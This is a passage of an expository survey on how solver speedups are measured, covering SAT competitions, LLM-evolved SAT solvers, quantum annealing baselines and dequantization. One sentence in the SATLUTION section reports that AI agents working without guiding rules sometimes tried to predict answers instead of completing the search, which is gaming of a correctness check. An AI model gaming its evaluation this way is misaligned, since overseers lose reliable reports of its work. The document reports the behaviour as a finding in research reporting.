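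In a talk about the museum, Biere (2023) presented it as a reply to Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who had said that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in almost 20 years. Neither side is neutral, since Sakallah and Marques-Silva invented GRASP and Biere wrote several of the later winning solvers. But both views can be right, because solvers can get faster year after year without a breakthrough.

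In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimated that performance in the SAT competitions of the time rose by 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem, as quoted by AI Impacts. Over 20 years, that would make solvers between 3 and 16 times as fast. Gains on individual formulas varied widely around this average. Grace also noted that retrospective surveys, which use formulas chosen after the fact, show much faster progress than the competitions do.

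Solvers for linear and integer programming show a similar pattern. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch and colleagues compared solvers from about 2001 with those of 2020. They estimated that better algorithms made linear programming about 9 times as fast and mixed-integer programming about 50 times as fast, while hardware contributed a factor of about 20 to each. The algorithmic gains were roughly 12% and 22% a year. The linear programming gain is far below the 66% a year that Bixby's figures imply for 1988 to 2004, although the two studies used different test problems.

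Koch and colleagues warned that their averages understate progress because the averages leave out problems the old programs could not solve in a reasonable time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from algorithms and hardware at three to six orders of magnitude, and attributes it to decades of small improvements rather than any single technique.

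These studies all point to steady progress, but part of the steadiness comes from averaging. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) partly attributes the smooth curve in an older series of tests on commercial optimisation solvers to combining many problems of varying difficulty. The same applies to SAT scores. Suppose no earlier solver could handle five of the 400 formulas from 2025, and a new method made them trivial. That would be a dramatic jump for anyone who needed those five, but it would improve the PAR-2 score by only 125 seconds, or about 5%.

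### Was Chaff a discontinuity?

If any SAT solver made a sudden jump, it was most likely Chaff. Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues reported in *Chaff: Engineering an Efficient SAT Solver* (2001) that the solver was 10 to 100 times as fast as GRASP and other rivals on difficult formulas. The two decades that Sakallah and Marques-Silva describe as having no breakthrough also began around then.

A tenfold gain would take 16 to 47 years at Grace's rate of 5–15% a year. Chaff appeared five years after GRASP, so it would have been about 11 to 42 years ahead of the trend, a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. A hundredfold gain would put Chaff 28 to 89 years ahead, still short of a large discontinuity. But Grace measured that rate years after Chaff, when the field was more mature. Progress was probably faster in the 1990s because clause learning was new. If solvers had been improving tenfold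 every five years, a tenfold gain in 2001 would have been on trend.

The SAT Museum cannot settle the question because it has only two solvers from before Chaff, GRASP and a 1992 winner called Böhm, which are too few to establish a trend. Their order also depends on the test set. On the formulas from 2002, Chaff ranks above GRASP and GRASP above Böhm, as one would expect, but on the formulas from 2021, Böhm ranks above both. The early solvers probably solve so few modern formulas that small differences decide their order.

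Chaff was probably a real jump for the hardware-verification formulas of its day, but not a robust discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. The advance was more in engineering than in theory, since Chaff took clause learning from GRASP and made each step require much less computation.

### SATLUTION and the 2025 competition

Language models began to change solver development in the 2020s. At first, researchers let them rewrite only selected parts of a solver, such as the rule for choosing the next variable. With this approach, Sun and colleagues' *AutoSAT* (2026) outperformed MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas and Kissat on four.

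Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* with SATLUTION, a system built at the chip company NVIDIA in which AI agents edit an entire solver. They gave it five solvers from the 2024 competition and a set of written rules. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another wrote the code. A candidate first had to compile and pass 115 easy tests, then give correct answers with valid proofs on harder formulas. If it passed, 800 computing nodes ran it on all 400 formulas from 2024 in about an hour, and the agents received the results.

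Over 70 cycles, 11 versions crashed on some formulas, four failed the correctness checks and nine were significantly slower. The human-written rules seem to have mattered. In an early trial of 20 cycles without them, seven versions failed and eight became much worse, sometimes because the agents had tried to predict the answer instead of completing the search. Yu and colleagues also withheld the PAR-2 score until after cycle 33 to keep the agents from optimising for it.

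They then ran the best versions on the 2025 formulas, which had played no part in the development. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400, against 334 for AE-Kissat-MAB, the official winner, and 331 for Kissat-public. The best version beat the official winner by 13 formulas, or about 4%. That is a clear lead by the competition's standards, since first and second place were only three formulas apart in the same test. But it is far from a tenfold speedup, and a few good years might bring a similar gain.

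The comparison must use the results from Yu and colleagues' own computers, on which SATLUTION solved 347 formulas and AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334. AE-Kissat-MAB solved 327 in the official results, so comparing SATLUTION's 347 with that number would give a lead of 20 instead of 13, overstating it by about half.

A retrospective test like this can show that improvements carry over to formulas outside the development set. It is weaker evidence than winning the competition, where teams submit one fixed program before they see the formulas. After the event, developers can try many versions and report the best ones, while their rivals have no chance to respond. Outsiders also cannot rerun SATLUTION because its code is closed, as *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) points out.

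The developers of AE-Kissat-MAB, one of the 2025 winners, had themselves used language models to improve an existing solver, so Yu and colleagues were only partly right to describe the winners as human-designed. AE-Kissat-MAB won under competition conditions, but its advantage was limited to satisfiable formulas. It solved 173 of these, against 163 for Kissat-public, and did not reach the top three on unsatisfiable formulas.

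### The 2026 competition

In 2026 the organisers created separate sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers follow the same rules as other solvers but cannot win the regular prizes.

*Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the research group SAtRes, which develops the parallel solver Mallob, gives the main results:

| Track | Winner | Processor cores | Time limit | Formulas solved |
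|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | satsuma-iter+kissat | 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel | mallob-quick | 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud | mallob-quick | 800 | 200 s | 301 |

The main-track winner solved 276 formulas, 51 fewer than the 2025 winner. The organisers had chosen different formulas, so the drop does not mean that solvers got worse. The table also shows that extra computing power helps little on hard instances. The cloud track allowed 160,000 core-seconds per formula, 32 times as many as the main track, but its winner solved only 25 more formulas. In the main and parallel tracks, the winning entries combined Kissat or Mallob with Satsuma, a tool that detects symmetries in a formula so that the solver does not search equivalent cases repeatedly.

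Two teams have announced victories for AI-made solvers. A joint team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the satisfiable category of the parallel AI track, according to *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026), a promotional article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The article adds that an AI-tuned solver had to beat the best conventional one to receive an award. That would make the result significant, but the published rules contain no such condition and give an award to the best AI solver in each track. Green and colleagues report that their solver won "the SAT track", but they name satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner for 2026, so theirs presumably won one of the AI sub-tracks.

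AI agents have also written solvers for related problems from scratch. *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) describes CoreForge, which language models built from research papers rather than an existing program. CoreForge is designed for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) presents an AI-written solver for formulas that contain linear inequalities. It solved more instances than OpenSMT, the 2026 competition winner in that category, with time limits of both 30 and 1,200 seconds. This test was again retrospective, and it compared a tuned program with OpenSMT at its default settings. The developers also could not rule out that the model had reproduced code from existing solvers in its training data.

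### Solvers for a single family of formulas

Much larger speedups are possible if a solver has to handle only one kind of formula. Green and colleagues took 31,809 formulas from more than 20 years of competitions, sorted into 189 families by origin. For each family, they gave an AI agent 80% of the formulas and asked it to write a specialised solver, which they tested on the other 20%. A solver took about an hour and a half to produce and cost $37 on average.

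The baseline for each family was whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on that family's training formulas. The specialist solvers scored better on 121 of the 189 families. On average they improved the PAR-2 score 12-fold, or 5-fold including the time to check answers. On 32 families the improvement was more than 1,000-fold, excluding checking time.

The largest ratios need careful reading. On the binary-tree-parity family, the improvement was about 323,000-fold. The time limit was 600 seconds and the worst possible score was 1,200, so the specialist must have averaged less than four thousandths of a second. If the general solvers timed out on most of these formulas, the ratio depends more on the time limit than on how long they would have taken to finish. On another family, a 917-fold improvement became a loss when checking time was included, because the specialist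 produced proofs that were quick to write but slow to check.

The agents achieved all this by recognising the original problem behind the formula and applying a known method to it, without inventing new algorithms. One specialist, for example, recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves by counting that the board has too few rows. Other formulas encode parity constraints, which state whether an odd or even number of variables is true. Clause learning can need exponentially long proofs for these, whereas Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for systems of linear equations, takes polynomial time. A 1,000-fold gain on such a family shows that general solvers were using the wrong method for it, but is not evidence about SAT as a whole.

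Most specialist solvers will not run on formulas from other families, and even a small change within a family can make them perform badly. One solver did 10,000 times worse than the baseline because a single test formula had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, which the agent had never seen in training. Without that formula, the solver did 14 times better than the baseline.

Green and colleagues also tried specialists inside five real systems, including tools for verifying software and for installing compatible software packages. On new inputs, the specialists beat the existing tools in two of the five, both of which check whether two circuits compute the same function. In one of these, based on the open-source hardware project OpenTitan, the specialist was about twice as fast as the existing tool, including checking time, on eight of 16 new circuit pairs. It could not handle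 the other eight, which the existing tool also finished.

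## Measured speedups that depended on a weak baseline

In the SAT competitions, the organisers choose the formulas and the time limit, and every solver is compared with the strongest solvers of its year. Researchers who announce a speedup elsewhere usually choose the instances, the baseline and the timing method themselves. If the baseline is weak, their conclusion can be wrong even when every measurement is accurate. Many of the best-documented cases concern quantum computers, but claims about neural networks and unconventional circuits have led to similar disputes.

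### Time to solution

Most of the quantum claims concern the Ising model, a problem from physics. It has N variables called spins, each either +1 or −1, and an energy that depends on the individual spins and on which linked spins agree. The task is to find the assignment of spins with the lowest energy. Many other search problems, including the travelling salesman problem, can be rewritten in this form.

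Simulated annealing, a standard method on ordinary computers, flips one spin at a time. It accepts every flip that lowers the energy and some that raise it, though it accepts fewer of those as a simulated temperature falls. A quantum annealer, such as one of D-Wave's machines, represents each spin with a superconducting circuit called a qubit. The annealer starts in a quantum state that combines all assignments and gradually turns on the energy function. It can sometimes tunnel through an energy barrier that simulated annealing would have to climb over.

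Neither method finds the best solution on every run. Researchers therefore report the time to solution, which is usually the time needed to find the best solution at least once with a probability of 99%. If one run takes time t and succeeds with probability s, then

time to solution = t × ln(1 − 0.99) / ln(1 − s)

If each run succeeds with probability s, the probability that R independent runs all fail is (1 − s)^R. Setting this to 0.01 gives R = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − s), the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success. If a run takes 20 microseconds and succeeds 1% of the time, the machine needs 459 runs, or about 9 milliseconds.

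The result depends on what t includes. A D-Wave machine has to read out the spins after every run, and each readout took about 200 microseconds in the experiments in *Recent quantum runtime (dis)advantages* (Tuziemski, Pawłowski and colleagues, 2025). Counting readout raises the time in this example from 9 milliseconds to about 100.

### How a fair-looking test can mislead

In *Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (2014), Rønnow, Wang and colleagues tested a 503-qubit D-Wave machine on random Ising instances and found no evidence of a quantum speedup in the full data set. They also worked out how such a test could falsely show a speedup.

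A method can seem to scale well if every run has the same length, whatever the size of the instance. If that length is great enough, runs on small instances almost always succeed, and the time to solution barely rises with size because most of the time spent on small instances is wasted. Rønnow and colleagues demonstrated this with two programs on ordinary computers, simulated annealing and a simulation of quantum annealing. The simulated quantum annealer appeared to gain on simulated annealing as size increased when it always ran for 10,000 steps, but it fell behind when both programs used the best run length for each size.

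Differences in hardware can also inflate a measured speedup. A quantum annealer uses N qubits for N spins and changes them all at once, whereas a program on one processor core updates them in turn, so part of the annealer's growing lead comes from ordinary parallelism. To remove that part, Rønnow and colleagues divide the ratio of running times by N, as if simulated annealing ran on a chip that also grew with the number of spins.

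Annealing time is only part of wall-clock time, which also includes setup, cooling and readout. Annealing time is relevant to the physics and to how larger machines might perform, but a user has to wait for the whole process.

The choice of opponent determines what a speedup means. Rønnow and colleagues distinguish five kinds:

| Kind of speedup | Ordinary algorithm used for comparison |
|---|---|
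| Provable | Every possible algorithm, with a proof that none can do better |
| Strong | The best possible algorithm, even if nobody has found it |
| Quantum speedup, without an adjective | The best available algorithm |
| Potential | One particular algorithm or set of algorithms |
| Limited | An algorithm that takes the same approach as the quantum device |

A potential speedup can disappear when someone tries a better ordinary algorithm. This has also happened to some speedups that were based on theory instead of measurements.

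### Google's factor of 100 million

*What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?* (Denchev, Boixo and colleagues at Google, 2015) compared a newer machine, the D-Wave 2X, with simulated annealing. On instances with 945 variables, the D-Wave machine was 1.8 × 10^8 times as fast.

The researchers built these instances to make simulated annealing fail. The basic unit is a pair of clusters with eight spins each. Links within a cluster favour equal spins, and four more links connect the two clusters. A field of strength 1 pushes each spin in the strong cluster down, while a field of strength 0.44 pushes each spin in the weak cluster up. In the best solution, all 16 spins point down, because flipping the weak cluster from up to down raises its energy in the field by 7.04 units (8 × 2 × 0.44) but lowers the energy of the links to the strong cluster by 8 units (4 × 2).

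Early on, however, the weak cluster follows its own field and points up. Simulated annealing can correct this only by flipping the eight spins one at a time. Halfway through, at least eight of the cluster's 16 internal links connect opposite spins, which makes the energy barrier tall. The barrier is also narrow, because only eight spins have to change, and a quantum annealer can tunnel through it by flipping them together. Google's team connected many such pairs into a network with random links between the strong clusters.

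Denchev and colleagues tuned simulated annealing for every instance size but stated its running time for a single processor core. A typical instance with 945 variables took a billion runs on average, each with about 47 million spin updates. At five updates per nanosecond, one core would need more than three months. Because the runs are independent, a million cores could finish in about ten seconds. Dividing the speedup by the number of variables, as Rønnow and colleagues suggest, would reduce it from a factor of 180 million to about 190,000. Denchev and colleagues acknowledged that parallel hardware mattered, but they expected future annealers to have more links between spins, which would leave less room for parallel updates.

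Quantum Monte Carlo, an algorithm that imitates tunnelling on an ordinary computer, was also up to 10^8 times slower than the D-Wave machine, but its running time grew with problem size at a similar rate. The machine therefore had a very large constant-factor advantage over it but no clear advantage in scaling.

Denchev and colleagues wrote that these results did not justify claiming a quantum speedup, because other ordinary algorithms could solve most such instances about as fast as the D-Wave machine or faster. Three of them knew the distinction well from working on the 2014 paper with Rønnow. One of the faster algorithms, Hamze–de Freitas–Selby, treats each group of four spins as one large spin and optimises over many of these at once, so the barrier never forms. The Google team expected such algorithms to become ineffective once the next generation of annealers had denser connections.

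Mandrà, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems*, compared a wider range of algorithms on Google's instances. The D-Wave machine scaled better than simulated annealing and other ordinary methods that gradually change one control parameter, such as temperature. But general-purpose algorithms that flip whole groups of spins scaled better than the D-Wave machine, as did algorithms tailored to the clusters, which also came close to its absolute running times. Mandrà and colleagues considered the comparison with tailored algorithms slightly unfair because the developers of those algorithms knew the structure of the instances in advance, though Google's team had used the same kind of knowledge to design instances that suited the machine.

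The advantage over simulated annealing remained, as did the evidence that the machine uses tunnelling to compute. It is less certain that this advantage would last on larger instances of the same kind. Mandrà and colleagues found that the share of instances with barriers too wide for tunnelling grew with size, and estimated that the scaling might change at about 2,000 qubits. Extrapolation can also underestimate the advantage. Google's team had used smaller instances on an older chip to predict a speedup factor of only 10^4 at 1,000 variables.

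### Later claims for quantum annealers

*Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) describes another set of specially built instances on which a D-Wave machine scaled better than simulated annealing. But simulated quantum annealing, which runs on an ordinary computer, scaled best by a significant margin, so the paper does not claim a quantum speedup.

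*Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing* (2024) uses a stronger baseline, parallel tempering with isoenergetic cluster moves. This method runs many copies of an instance at different temperatures and flips whole groups of spins. The paper calls it the best general heuristic then available. The goal was easier than in the earlier tests, since a solution only had to come within a given percentage of the lowest energy. With error correction added, the D-Wave machine scaled better than parallel tempering when the permitted gap was at least 1%.

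*Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization* (2025) reports tests of a different type of algorithm, the simulated bifurcation machine, which moves nearly all the spins in parallel according to equations from physics. The algorithm scaled at least as well as the annealer.

Tuziemski and colleagues repeated the annealing experiments and reproduced the claimed scaling when they counted only annealing time. But each anneal lasted between 0.5 and 27 microseconds, far less than the readout. The total time hardly changed with problem size, so they could not tell from the data whether the annealer scaled well or badly. A rough extrapolation suggests that annealers, which currently handle thousands of variables, might overtake the simulated bifurcation machine at around 100,000 if they gained qubits without becoming slower and ordinary hardware did not improve.

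### Memcomputing

Memcomputing machines are circuits whose elements have memory. Their designers hope the whole circuit will settle into a state that satisfies all of a problem's constraints. In *Memcomputing NP-complete problems in polynomial time using polynomial resources and collective states* (2015), Traversa, Ramella and colleagues demonstrated a small machine for Subset Sum. They acknowledged that noise would eventually limit it without error correction.

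Later work replaced the analogue machine with digital designs that an ordinary computer can simulate. *Evidence of Exponential Speed-Up in the Solution of Hard Optimization Problems* (Traversa, Cicotti and colleagues, 2018) compared such a simulation with winning solvers from the 2016 MaxSAT competition on several families of hard instances. The simulation was written in MATLAB, which is generally considered slow, and its running time grew only linearly with instance size.

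A simulation on an ordinary computer is an ordinary algorithm, so if it solved every instance in polynomial time, P would equal NP. Measurements on selected families of instances cannot show that it does, however large the instances are, and Traversa and colleagues presented the linear scaling as empirical evidence. Competition-winning solvers are also a weaker baseline than they seem if their developers tuned them for instances that differ from the test instances.

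Kowalsky, Albash and colleagues (2022) tested a different family of instances in *3-Regular Three-XORSAT Planted Solutions Benchmark of Classical and Quantum Heuristic Optimizers*. These instances are systems of parity constraints, which Gaussian elimination solves easily but which are very hard for programs that search by gradual improvement. A simulated memcomputing machine, a D-Wave annealer and several other specialised solvers all took time that grew exponentially with instance size. A program for ordinary graphics processors scaled best and was by far the fastest. Memcomputing may still be a useful heuristic for some families, but the linear scaling did not carry over to this one.

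### Neural networks for maximum independent set

The maximum independent set problem asks for the largest set of nodes in a network with no two linked. Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2022), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to solve this and related problems by minimising an energy function. They concluded that it matched or outperformed existing solvers and could handle problems with millions of variables. Katzgraber had also co-written the 2016 reply to Google.

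Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2023) responded with *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms in solving combinatorial optimization problems like maximum independent set*. Their greedy algorithm repeatedly selects a node with the fewest remaining neighbours and deletes those neighbours. On networks with a million nodes, it ran about 10,000 times as fast as the neural network and found much better solutions.

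Schuetz and colleagues replied that maximum independent set on sparse networks is an unrepresentative example because greedy algorithms do well on it. They cited dense instances where neural networks of this type had beaten greedy algorithms, and presented improved results of their own. Their method applies to many problems with little redesign and can handle millions of variables. But they had chosen the sparse networks for the original paper themselves, and a textbook method outperformed theirs on those networks, contrary to their claim to match or beat existing solvers.

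*What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization* (Böther, Kißig and colleagues, 2022) examined an earlier neural solver for the same problem, in which a trained network guides a tree search. Replacing the network's output with random numbers gave results that were about as good. The solver's success came from conventional techniques used alongside the network, such as shrinking the instance before the search. The same test on another solver, based on reinforcement learning, showed that its network was responsible for the good solutions. Comparing the two solvers with competing solvers could not have revealed this difference.

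### Kipu Quantum's runtime claims

The company Kipu Quantum sells a method that combines ordinary and quantum computing. Simulated annealing first finds a fairly good assignment. A quantum circuit then samples new assignments, biased towards the first, and a short search on an ordinary computer improves the best samples. Chandarana, Gomez Cadavid and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Quantum Advantage with Digital Quantum Optimization*, ran the method on 156-qubit IBM processors. They claimed it reached good approximate solutions up to 80 times as fast as the commercial solver CPLEX and, in the best case, more than 3.5 times as fast as simulated annealing.

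The team built the instances around the layout of IBM's chip, generating 250 at a time and selecting some of the hardest for the ordinary solvers. Instances that were hard for CPLEX tended to be easy for simulated annealing and vice versa, so the team drew the instances for each solver from a different random distribution. The energy function also contained products of three variables, which CPLEX cannot handle directly, so the team had to rewrite them using many additional variables and constraints.

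One test compared the quantum method with simulated annealing and CPLEX on an instance chosen as the hardest of 250. The quantum method took 0.506 seconds, simulated annealing about 4 seconds and CPLEX between 31 and 51. CPLEX also needed only about 4 seconds when it started from the same assignment as the quantum circuit. The shared starting point therefore removed most of CPLEX's disadvantage on this instance, but on another it only cut CPLEX's time from 17 to 14 seconds.

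The 0.506 seconds is a calculated total: 0.3 seconds for simulated annealing, 0.2 seconds for 2,000 runs of the quantum circuit at an assumed rate of 10,000 per second, and 0.006 seconds for the final search. Ordinary computing made up more than half of the quantum method's time. The team left out the time to compile the circuit, on the grounds that instances with the same layout can share one compiled circuit. The *Quantum Optimization Benchmarking Library* (2025) likewise gives idealised estimates for Kipu's method in a comparison with CPLEX and Gurobi. One run that it records in full took 61 seconds, nearly all on the quantum processor.

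Tuziemski and colleagues challenged both Kipu's timing and the solvers it was compared against. Kipu had not published its instances, so they generated similar ones. On these, the simulated bifurcation machine and a better-tuned version of simulated annealing both outperformed Kipu's published results overall. At 100 variables, Kipu's solution was better by about 0.002 in the ratio to the best known energy, but the simulated bifurcation machine took half the time. They stressed that they were not claiming their own solver was superior, because they had deliberately copied Kipu's practice of reporting the best instance or an average over five.

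D-Wave, a competitor, tested whether the quantum step contributed anything. In *Comparing Quantum Annealing and BF-DCQO*, Farré, Ordog and colleagues (2025) replaced that step with a single pass through the variables, starting from a random assignment and flipping a variable only if this improved the solution. The results were as good as or better than those in two earlier Kipu papers. Böther and colleagues applied the same kind of test to the neural solver, and it is stronger evidence than another speed comparison between competitors. The test did not cover the instances in the runtime paper. Farré and colleagues had to generate most of their instances themselves, and they received one original instance only a year after asking for it.

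They also report that D-Wave's own annealer found far better solutions than Kipu's method, in much less time. But each quantum machine looked best on instances that fitted its wiring. When Tuziemski and colleagues ran a D-Wave annealer on instances like those in the runtime paper, it did much worse than every other solver they considered. The links in these instances do not match D-Wave's chip, so the machine had to represent single variables by long, error-prone chains of qubits.

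### The claimants' own benchmark

In March 2026, Kipu's team and researchers from IBM and the Zuse Institute Berlin published a more careful comparison, *The Quest for Quantum Advantage in Combinatorial Optimization* (Chandarana, Gomez Cadavid and colleagues, 2026). They tested a newer version of the method on 20 instances with 156 variables. The baselines now included an improved form of parallel tempering that the team had written itself. The table gives the geometric mean time to solution, in seconds, for two families of ten instances.

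| Method | Family with 1,128 terms | Family with 1,323 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Improved parallel tempering | 1.87 | 2.11 |
| Kipu's quantum–ordinary method | 13.73 | 24.60 |
| Simulated annealing | 45.65 | 46.26 |

The quantum method would have had a speedup of 3.3 on the first family and 1.9 on the second if simulated annealing had been the only baseline. It was about 7 and 12 times slower, respectively, than parallel tempering. The team mentions that standard parallel tempering performed worse than its own version, so even a well-known algorithm can be a weak baseline if its code has not been optimised.

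The times for the quantum method exclude about six seconds for compiling the circuit, submitting it, preparing it on IBM's servers and returning the data. The team also left out comparable network and startup delays for the ordinary solvers. It argues that some of the quantum method's extra work could be done in advance, but a user with a single new instance would still have to wait.

The paper concludes that the combined method can compete with strong ordinary solvers, but that the results do not establish a quantum advantage. It also leaves open how much the quantum step contributes, because it does not test the method without that step. The 2025 claim is now limited to an advantage over simulated annealing on instances designed for the chip.

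### Other recent claims

Some claimed speedups compare measured solver times with calculated times for machines that do not exist yet. *Constraint-oriented biased quantum search for general constrained combinatorial optimization problems* (2025) projects that a new quantum algorithm could beat the commercial solvers Gurobi and Hexaly by factors of up to 1,000. The projection assumes a powerful future quantum computer that takes 6.5 nanoseconds per operation. The paper calls this assumption optimistic but not unrealistic, and suggests that many of the gains would remain on slower hardware.

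Even a proven advantage in the number of steps may not save any time. In Simon's problem, an algorithm has to find a hidden pattern in a function by querying it, and a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries. An experiment on IBM processors confirmed this advantage for a restricted version with 29-bit inputs. Tuziemski and colleagues do not dispute the result, but they estimate that the quantum computer would take about 2 seconds, while brute force on one graphics processor took 0.035 seconds. They estimate that the quantum computer would overtake brute force at 60 bits, where noise would ruin the computation on current machines.

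Hattori and Hatomura (2026), in *Feedback-based quantum optimization and its classical counterpart*, derived a classical counterpart for each quantum algorithm and compared the two on small instances. The quantum algorithms sometimes found better solutions, while the classical ones tended to converge faster. This is evidence of a possible, limited quantum advantage in solution quality, but tests on small instances cannot show whether it would persist on larger ones.

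Quantum computers may already have an advantage on other tasks. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* announced three papers in July 2026 with results beyond leading classical methods. The papers concern sampling from quantum circuits and simulating quantum systems, so they do not show that a quantum computer can find a good schedule or route faster. Classical methods are also strong competitors in simulation. A month later, *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (Hernández, 2026) reported that a classical computation had been more accurate than a quantum annealer for some Ising models with random links.

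## Dequantization: quantum speedups matched by ordinary algorithms

A weak baseline can also mislead in theoretical work, because theorists usually compare a new quantum algorithm with the best ordinary algorithm published so far. When a better ordinary algorithm removes most or all of a quantum algorithm's claimed advantage, computer scientists say it has dequantized the quantum algorithm. The best-known example comes from online shopping.

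### A quantum algorithm for recommendations

Kerenidis and Prakash (2016), in *Quantum Recommendation Systems*, considered a company such as Amazon or Netflix, whose data form a matrix with a row for each of m users and a column for each of n products. Most entries are missing. If users fall into a small number of types, as is usually assumed, their true preferences are close to a matrix of low rank k, one whose rows are all combinations of the same k basic rows.

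Earlier algorithms reconstructed the whole low-rank matrix, which takes time polynomial in m and n. But the company needs only one good product for one user, so Kerenidis and Prakash designed a quantum algorithm that picks one product at random from the user's row of the low-rank matrix. Each product's probability is proportional to the square of its entry, so products the user would probably like come up most often.

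The quantum computer starts with a superposition that represents the user's known ratings. It keeps only the strongest patterns in the data (the singular vectors with the largest singular values), and a measurement then yields a product to recommend. The running time is polynomial in k but polylogarithmic in mn, which means it grows like a fixed power of log(mn). For 100 million users and a million products, the matrix has 10^14 entries, but the base-2 logarithm of 10^14 is only about 47. Kerenidis and Prakash described their running time as exponentially smaller than that of ordinary algorithms when k is a small constant.

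No computer can read a million ratings in 47 steps, so the algorithm needs the data in a convenient form beforehand. Kerenidis and Prakash assumed each row was stored in a binary tree. The leaves hold the entries, and every node above them holds the sum of the squares of the entries below it. A new rating changes only one path through the tree, so updates are quick. The quantum computer must also be able to query the trees in superposition.

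Many quantum machine-learning algorithms assumed that the quantum states they needed were available, so this explicit design made the claim unusually strong. Preskill (2018), in *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond*, called it a significant speedup for a real-world application, but added that there was no convincing argument that an ordinary computer could not do the same.

### Tang's reply

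Tang (2018), in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems*, set out to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match the quantum one, but instead found an ordinary algorithm that does. Tang's algorithm uses the same trees, because a tree that helps a quantum computer prepare a state also lets an ordinary computer draw random samples.

The basic operation is length-squared sampling, which picks an entry of a row with probability proportional to the entry's square. Suppose a user's ratings for four products are a = (1, 2, 2, 0). The squares are 1, 4, 4 and 0, totaling 9. The left half of the tree holds 5 of the 9 and the right half holds 4, so the algorithm goes left with probability 5/9. It then picks the second product with probability 4/5, which gives the required 4/9 overall. For a row of a million products, this takes about 20 choices.

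Next, the algorithm makes a low-rank sketch of the matrix. It samples q rows, favouring those with large entries, and then q columns in a similar way. This leaves a q × q matrix whose size does not depend on m or n. Frieze, Kannan and Vempala showed in 1998 that the main patterns in such a sample closely match those in the full matrix. Each pattern is approximately a weighted sum of the sampled rows, so the algorithm needs to store only the weights.

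To see how a particular user fits these patterns, the algorithm compares the user's row with each sampled row, again using only samples. If x is the user's row and y is a sampled row, the algorithm repeatedly picks an entry i of x by length-squared sampling and calculates y_i/x_i. The average of these ratios, multiplied by the sum of the squares in x, approaches the inner product of the two rows, which measures how similar they are. The algorithm then uses some arithmetic on small matrices to express the user's row of the low-rank matrix as a weighted sum of the sampled rows.

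Writing out that sum would take at least n steps, so the algorithm draws a product from it by rejection sampling. Suppose the two sampled rows are a = (1, 2, 2, 0) and b = (1, 0, −2, 2), both with weight 1, where negative numbers are dislikes. Their sum is (2, 2, 0, 2), so products 1, 2 and 4 should each come up a third of the time. The algorithm picks a or b with equal probability, because both have the same sum of squares, and draws a product i from that row. It accepts the product with probability (a_i + b_i)² / (2(a_i² + b_i²)) and otherwise starts again.

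| Product | a | b | Sum | Chance of drawing it | Chance of accepting it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/9 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/9 |

The last column has the right proportions. A third of all attempts succeed, so the algorithm needs three attempts on average. It looks up only the entries for the products it draws.

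### The two running times

Let R be the square root of the sum of all squared entries in the matrix, divided by the singular value below which the algorithms ignore a pattern. R² is an upper limit on the rank of the approximation, so R is roughly √k. Leaving out a factor that is constant for most users, the running times are:

- Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum algorithm: R × polylog(mn)
- Tang's ordinary algorithm: R^24 / (ε^12 η^6) × log(mn), up to further logarithmic factors

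Here ε is the permitted error and η describes how blurred the cutoff for singular values may be. Both running times grow no faster than a power of log(mn), so the quantum algorithm no longer has an exponential advantage. The large exponents come from the sketch, because Tang's analysis requires about q = R^8/(ε^4 η²) sampled rows, and finding the patterns in a q × q matrix takes about q³ steps.

With k = 10, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.2, q is 2.5 billion and q³ is about 1.6 × 10^28. The sketch would have 25 times as many rows as a matrix with one row for each of 100 million users. Tang acknowledged that the exponents and constants made direct use infeasible, but suspected the true exponents were much smaller.

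*Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues, 2020) tested this on problems that included film recommendations and investment portfolios. The algorithms performed better than the theoretical bounds suggested, but they got noticeably worse as the matrix's rank or condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value) rose. They worked well only on very large matrices with a low rank and a low condition number, and many real data sets don't meet those conditions.

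### From an exponential gap to a fourth power

Tang's method spread quickly. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* that researchers used it to dequantize algorithms for principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, and for solving low-rank systems of linear equations. Chia and colleagues then extended it to quantum singular value transformation, a general framework that covers much of quantum linear algebra.

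The exponents for ordinary algorithms also fell. Let ρ be the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, divided by its largest singular value. With the condition number and accuracy fixed, quantum algorithms for linear systems look up the data about ρ times. Ordinary algorithms needed about ρ^6 lookups at first and about ρ^4 by 2023.

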